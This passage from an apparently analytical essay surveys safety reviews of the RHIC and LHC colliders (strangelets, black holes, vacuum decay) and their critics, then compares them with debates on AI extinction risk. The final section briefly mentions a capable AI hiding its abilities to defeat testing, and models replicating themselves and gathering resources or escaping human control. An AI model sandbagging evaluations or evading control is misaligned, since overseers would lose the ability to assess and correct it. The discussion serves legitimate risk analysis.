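Debris from a cosmic-ray impact on the Moon moves fast, whereas a strangelet from the middle of a head-on collision at RHIC could be almost at rest. For the strangelet in the example above, Jaffe and colleagues give the chance of surviving the slowdown in lunar soil as e^(−350(γ−1)), where γ is 1 for an object at rest and rises with its speed. The chance is about 17% at a tenth of the speed of light, 0.07% at two tenths and five in 100 million at three tenths. A strangelet from the middle of a RHIC-like collision on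 the Moon would start with a γ of about 100 and have virtually no chance of surviving.

The lunar bound therefore depends on how many strangelets would emerge slowly enough to survive. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that a small share would, and calculated these limits for ten years of RHIC:

| Natural collisions that count | Energy | Upper limit on the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron | Older accelerator | 2×10⁻¹¹ |
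| Gold on iron | Older accelerator | 2×10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron | RHIC | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron | RHIC | 1 (no limit) |

The RHIC reviewers preferred the strictest limit because they expected strangelets to be more likely at low energy and thought iron was a reasonable substitute for gold. But the Moon's survival provides less evidence of safety as the natural collisions considered become more like RHIC's.

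Dar and colleagues, theorists at CERN, made the worst-case assumption that strangelets form only in the middle of the collision. None of the lunar limits apply in that case, so they looked instead at cosmic rays that collide head-on in space, where a strangelet would be slow and would drift until a forming star swept it up. If p is the chance of making a strangelet in one collision, they calculated that an average star would contain 10¹⁶p strangelets. A strangelet would consume its star in an explosion resembling a supernova. Our galaxy has only a few supernovae per thousand years, so p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would make 2×10¹⁰ collisions a year, which puts the risk below 2×10⁻⁹ a year, or 2×10⁻⁸ over its lifetime.

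Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, pointed out loopholes in this bound too. A strangelet might last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. It would then have time to stop in the material around RHIC and start growing, but in space it would decay long before a star could form around it. A strangelet in space would also meet mostly hydrogen, which might turn it into something harmless, whereas heavier nuclei on Earth might not. Kent also objected more generally that a bound can be no more certain than its assumptions, so to show that a risk is below one in 100 million, one has to be about that sure of every assumption used to derive it.

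Jaffe and colleagues accepted the point about lifetimes in their revised report and credited Wagner as well as Kent for raising it. They conceded that "there is no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger from strangelets. They replied that the loopholes required contrived physics, that closing them had never been central to their case, and that escaping a bound does not make a disaster more likely. I think that is right as far as it goes, but it makes the case rely more on theory again, and the evidence from nature was meant to reduce that reliance.

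### How small is small enough?

In the first version of their report, Jaffe and colleagues were much more confident about these numbers. Kent records that they described limits as weak as one in 5,000 as "a comfortable margin of error". They also wrote that the supernova bound was 10⁸ times lower than safety required, although a bound 10⁸ times higher would allow the certain destruction of the Earth. Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", which is how long a risk of 2×10⁻⁹ a year takes to add up to one expected disaster.

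After Kent complained, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassurances and said they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. As Kent understood it, the government had authorised RHIC based on the first version. In October 2002, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

Kent suggested multiplying each bound by the number of people who would die. With six billion people alive, a bound of 2×10⁻⁸ allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the lunar limit of 10⁻⁵ allows up to 60,000. He argued that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone could not justify running it. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN theorists, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. If De Rújula meant that a bound is not an estimate, Kent agreed. Kent thought the true risk was probably zero, but argued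 that the bound did not prove it.

Kent derived an acceptable level of risk from British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million a year. Scaling this to the whole population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and counting future generations over the next billion years would lower it to about 10⁻²². The strangelet bounds are far above both limits. The vacuum bound for gold, even with the mass factor restored, is 6×10⁻²⁶ a year, which meets both limits if one ignores the observation selection effect and the chance that vacuum decay would also kill beings elsewhere.

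Some people at Brookhaven and CERN preferred to compare the experiments' risk with the risk of a large asteroid ending human life, which is roughly 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that no one is entitled to impose an avoidable danger just because people already face an unavoidable one.

Other critics were more concerned with who had done the reviewing. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who had led the Pugwash disarmament conferences, wrote in 2000 that many colleagues cared more about public relations than about complete objectivity. He proposed two opposing teams, one of which would look for ways the experiment could go wrong. Kent took that role in his paper on loopholes. The American judge Richard Posner objected in his 2004 book *Catastrophe* that the reviewers had a stake in the machine, and he wanted a federal board with the power to forbid dangerous research. Kapusta defended the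 committee in his 2008 history.

Posner also attempted a cost-benefit analysis. He valued RHIC's benefits at $2.1 billion, its costs at $1.7 billion and human extinction at $500 trillion. With a one in 10 million chance of disaster each year for ten years, the expected loss from extinction is $500 million, which gives RHIC a net loss of $100 million. But Dar and colleagues had derived an upper limit on the probability that was fifty times lower. At that limit, the expected loss from extinction is $10 million and RHIC has a net gain of $390 million. Johnson got a net gain of $1.1 billion by changing the benefits and the value of a life to figures he thought equally defensible. Posner had admitted that he plucked his figure for the benefits "out of the air", so the analysis is probably of little use in deciding whether to run a collider.

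### Black holes at the LHC

Jaffe and colleagues had dismissed the risk of black holes at RHIC because gravity in its collisions would be far too weak. But in 2001, several physicists pointed out that gravity might be much stronger at short distances if space has extra hidden dimensions. In that case, the LHC might make a black hole every second.

CERN's 2003 safety report accepted that the LHC could produce tiny black holes, but relied on Stephen Hawking's prediction that they would evaporate almost at once. Nobody has observed this evaporation. In 2004, William Unruh, who had helped to establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes evaporate as Hawking predicted. Unruh later said that critics of the LHC had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

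CERN set up a second group in 2007, made up of theorists from its own staff. One member, Michelangelo Mangano, worked with Steven Giddings, who had helped raise the possibility of black holes at the LHC. They asked what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate. The Earth's survival did not show they were harmless, for much the same reason as with strangelets. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it could pass straight through the planet, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay.

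Giddings and Mangano first calculated how quickly a trapped black hole would grow. If spacetime has seven dimensions, the black hole would need at least six billion years to threaten the Earth, by which time the Sun may have engulfed it. With five dimensions, the minimum falls to 300,000 years. To cover such cases, they looked for objects dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Neutron stars are dense enough, but their strong magnetic fields can make cosmic rays lose energy before they hit. White dwarfs are less dense and some also have strong fields, but Giddings and Mangano found eight with a suitable mass, field and age. If the LHC could make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays should have made them in these stars too, and the stars would no longer exist.

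The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected in August 2008 that black holes might not behave as this model describes, and that very small ones might pass through a white dwarf. He suggested raising the LHC's energy in steps. Giddings and Mangano replied within three weeks that he had applied a formula inconsistently. According to Johnson, they had not answered the point about small black holes by late 2009.

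Johnson also noticed that the conclusions became more certain as they moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety group changed this to "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee wrote that the work excluded "any possibility" of danger. The committee also cited the survival of the Sun, which Giddings and Mangano had not relied on. Johnson sees a pattern of physicists abandoning one confident argument for another. His criticism of their tone is fair, but an argument can be sound even if physicists reached it late, and the argument from white dwarfs does not depend on whether Hawking was right.

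### What a court could decide

Opponents of the LHC sued in several countries. A Swiss court dismissed one case because CERN has immunity under its treaty with Switzerland, and the European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt. In Hawaii, Wagner and Luis Sancho argued that the American government had to prepare an environmental impact statement because it had contributed to the LHC. Judge Helen Gillmor ruled in 2008 that the government's role was too small to give her jurisdiction, though she added that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". None of these courts ruled on whether the LHC was safe.

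Johnson, a law professor, thought a court could order an experiment to stop. In 1946, an American appeals court stopped a coal mine from risking a landslide onto a railway, on the grounds that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But it is hard for a court to know which fears to take seriously, because a judge can't check the physics, nearly every qualified expert has a stake in the result, and no agency sets safety standards for colliders that a court could enforce. If judges stopped every experiment they couldn't understand, anyone could block research by making a complicated enough objection.

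Johnson proposed that courts examine the people and process behind a risk review. A judge could ask how new the underlying theory is, how often earlier assurances have failed, whether the calculations contain mistakes, and whether groupthink or self-interest might have affected the reviewers. Johnson thought CERN did not do well on these questions, but he took no position on whether the LHC should run. The answers can help a judge decide how far to trust a review, but not whether a black hole would stop in a white dwarf.

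John Ellis, a member of CERN's second safety group, told colleagues in August 2008 that the best answer to the critics was to get the LHC working, and that within weeks they would know the group had been right. Johnson pointed out that a slowly growing black hole could sit unnoticed inside the Earth for a very long time, so a few uneventful weeks would not rule one out. The LHC began colliding protons in November 2009, and RHIC ran from 2000 until early 2026.

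## What have writers on existential risk and AI taken from these reviews?

While physicists and lawyers argued about colliders, philosophers began to list them among the ways humanity might end. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He ranked possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by how likely he thought they were. A badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than humans but with the wrong goals, came fourth. Physics disasters came eighth, just below a catch-all entry for unforeseen causes.

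Bostrom credited the idea of vacuum decay to Coleman and De Luccia. He cited Turner and Wilczek, probably wrongly, for the reassurance that cosmic rays collide at far higher energy densities than accelerators reach. That argument comes from the other *Nature* paper, by Hut and Rees, which he did not cite.

The reassurance did not fully satisfy Bostrom. He wrote that something other than energy density might matter, and that a future experiment might combine the necessary conditions in a new way. Strumia's calculation later gave an example, since 1,000 Higgs bosons have never come together at one point in nature. But Bostrom worried more that there might be a more realistic disaster nobody has thought of yet, because physicists keep discovering strange phenomena.

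Bostrom also argued that a disaster can be an existential risk even if it later turns out to have been impossible. He called the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, the first existential risk that humans created, because there was still some concern that the atmosphere might ignite. Risk in this sense depends on what people know, so a good safety review can reduce it without changing the experiment.

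Rees, who co-wrote the 1983 *Nature* paper, returned to accelerator disasters in *Our Final Century* (2003) and *On the Future* (2018). In the later book he called them unlikely but wrote that "given the stakes, they should not be ignored". That is more cautious than the earlier paper's "completely negligible", though he was now also considering strangelets and black holes, for which the evidence from cosmic rays is weaker. The physicists Powell interviewed for *This astronomer fears a physics experiment could swallow up the entire universe* were less concerned. A CERN spokesman told him that the LHC was safe "for sure", because cosmic rays do the same thing in the atmosphere every day. CERN's own reviewers had found ten years earlier that this comparison was not enough to rule out danger from slow-moving black holes.

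Wilczek (2008), in *Big troubles, imagined and real*, gave several reasons for physicists to study doomsday scenarios. One, which he summed up as "Look before you leap", was that experiments often aim to produce conditions that do not occur naturally on Earth, or perhaps anywhere else, and these might bring new dangers. If some of these conditions occur nowhere else, the cosmic-ray argument cannot cover them. He also thought that slower threats, such as asteroids and the exhaustion of energy supplies, need preparation long in advance, and that past catastrophes might help explain why we have seen no aliens.

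### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Jaffe and colleagues put the chance of vacuum decay at RHIC below 2×10⁻²⁶, but the chance of a serious mistake in a scientific paper is always far greater than that. Kent had already objected that a bound can be no more certain than its assumptions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed a similar worry as a formula. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

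P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Here P(X|A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it is flawed. A safety report gives only P(X|A), but people want to know P(X), the overall probability of disaster.

Suppose a report puts P(X|A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound, at 10⁻²⁰. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that a disaster would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if it were. The first term is then about 10⁻²⁰ and the second is 10⁻⁶, so the probability of disaster is about one in a million, or 100 trillion times the report's figure. Refining the calculation until it gives 10⁻³⁰ would make almost no difference. Checking the argument, or working out what could happen if it failed, would help much more.

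A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate by Cokol and colleagues that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Even a good calculation can rest on a bad theory, as when Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb understood the theory in 1954, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. People also make arithmetic mistakes. Hospitals, for example, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are more reliable than that, but not by many orders of magnitude.

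They applied this to the strangelet bound of 2×10⁻⁹ a year that Dar and colleagues had calculated for RHIC. The argument takes around 30 steps. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance that the whole argument is flawed is about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound. Ord and colleagues also point out that RHIC ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the safety case for the observation selection effect. But the corrected limit was 10⁻¹² a year, which is stricter than the one from Dar and colleagues, so a flaw in a safety argument need not mean that the danger is greater. (Ord and colleagues make a historical slip of their own when they credit Hut and Rees with the first use of the cosmic-ray argument, which the Berkeley committee had used five years earlier.)

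In "Probing the Improbable", Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked backwards from the number of expected deaths from the LHC that society might accept. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, a figure they chose only as an illustration, the probability that the safety argument is flawed and the LHC destroys the Earth must be below 1.5×10⁻⁷. They generously assumed that only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality has a serious flaw. The probability of disaster if the argument is flawed must then be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified so low a figure. They concluded that CERN's safety report should not be the last word and that an interdisciplinary group should examine the question.

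This conclusion is quite sensitive to the value chosen for P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues used 0.1% in an example when they introduced their formula, and with that value the LHC passes their test, at 650 expected deaths. The right value could be far lower, because many flaws in the argument would leave a disaster as implausible as it was before. A dangerous black hole, for example, would still require hidden dimensions, rapid growth and a failure of Hawking's prediction that black holes evaporate. But this reasoning relies on physicists' sense of what is plausible, which the cosmic-ray argument was meant to avoid.

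Several independent arguments are much better than one, because a disaster can then happen only if they all fail. If three arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If they share an assumption that has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three fail is at least one in 1,000.

Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's study of black holes for combining arguments from evaporation, electric charge and the survival of white dwarfs. A black hole that did not evaporate would probably be unable to shed its charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival would be evidence that they are harmless. The argument from white dwarfs matters only if black holes could lose their charge without evaporating.

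Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil is safe. They see no more reason to expect disaster from dropping the pencil than from holding on to it, so the two risks cancel out. They accept that their own paper might be wrong, but even a reader who is 90% sure it is wrong should raise the 10⁻²⁰ in the example above to about 10⁻⁷.

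The formula matters much less when the stated probability is high. Ord and colleagues note that the formula might change 10% to 10.001%. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about one in ten.

### Comparisons with AI

In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described public alarm at the odds AI researchers give for a catastrophe. Those odds are often 10% or 20%, and sometimes far higher. By comparison, the strangelet bound that Kent thought too weak for RHIC was one in 50 million. Yet few writers have compared AI with the collider reviews. Writers who look to physics for a precedent mostly choose the first atomic bomb test.

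Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, treats the 1945 atomic bomb test as a precedent for deciding whether to launch an artificial general intelligence, a machine that can reason across many domains. But the physicists of 1945 thought the bomb was exceptionally unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, whereas AI experts disagree widely about what such a machine would do, according to Baum. He also notes that a bomb needs exotic materials, while an artificial general intelligence could run on any sufficiently powerful computer, which makes the technology harder to give up. Baum adds that if the machine had a 50% chance of killing everyone, but humanity had a 60% chance of dying out from other causes without it, launching it might be the safer choice, whereas nobody defended RHIC as a way to save humanity from something worse.

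In 2025 Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", which he defined as "the probability that we will lose control" of a superintelligence. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* gives his own figure as 90%. He thought that if several companies agreed on a method and calculated the number, this would create political pressure to take safety measures. The name is unfortunate, since Compton's figure of three in a million probably did not come from a calculation. But critics can at least check a stated probability, as Kent showed with RHIC.

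Companies may be reluctant to publish a frightening number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described a similar problem for physicists in his 2008 blog post *LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*. He thought the Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere (LA-602) was a real risk analysis, while the RHIC review was closer to public relations. He argued that scientists who admit to any uncertain danger now risk losing their funding, so they can be candid only if the project is secret and the public won't see the report for fifty years.

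Readers objected in the comments on the post, *History is always for someone and for some purpose*. One suggested that Teller's group could safely admit doubts because the military would have funded the bomb anyway. Another pointed out that a secret review leaves society unable to decide which risks to take. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted such fears to lead to "Not prohibition, analysis". Secrecy seems a poor way to get that analysis for AI, because it would keep outside reviewers from looking for mistakes.

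Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the Los Alamos report with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources, but that these risks needed further research, and it released the model anyway. Häggström sees a parallel with the Los Alamos report, which ended by calling further work "highly desirable". Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote that report a year after the bomb test, though both Häggström and Baum write as if the test went ahead despite that sentence. Häggström's main demand, that AI developers show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model, does not depend on the dates.

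He also explains why this would be difficult. Nobody has reliable probabilities for an AI catastrophe, and no finite set of tests can cover every situation that a model will meet. People kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A sufficiently capable model might also make test results worthless by hiding its abilities, a problem that collider reviewers did not face.

AI developers also have no equivalent of cosmic rays. The record for AI consists of earlier, weaker models, which Häggström thinks have caused no society-wide disaster mostly because they are not capable enough. Developers have no settled theory to rely on instead. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some experts consider it implausible that humans will lose control of AI, while others consider it likely.

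Writers also disagree about what level of risk is acceptable. Kent had proposed a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year for colliders. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, would accept a 2% chance that AI development causes human extinction, because other dangers threaten us anyway and AI might save us from them. Häggström thinks the current risk is well into double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new model separately, because at 2% per release, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.
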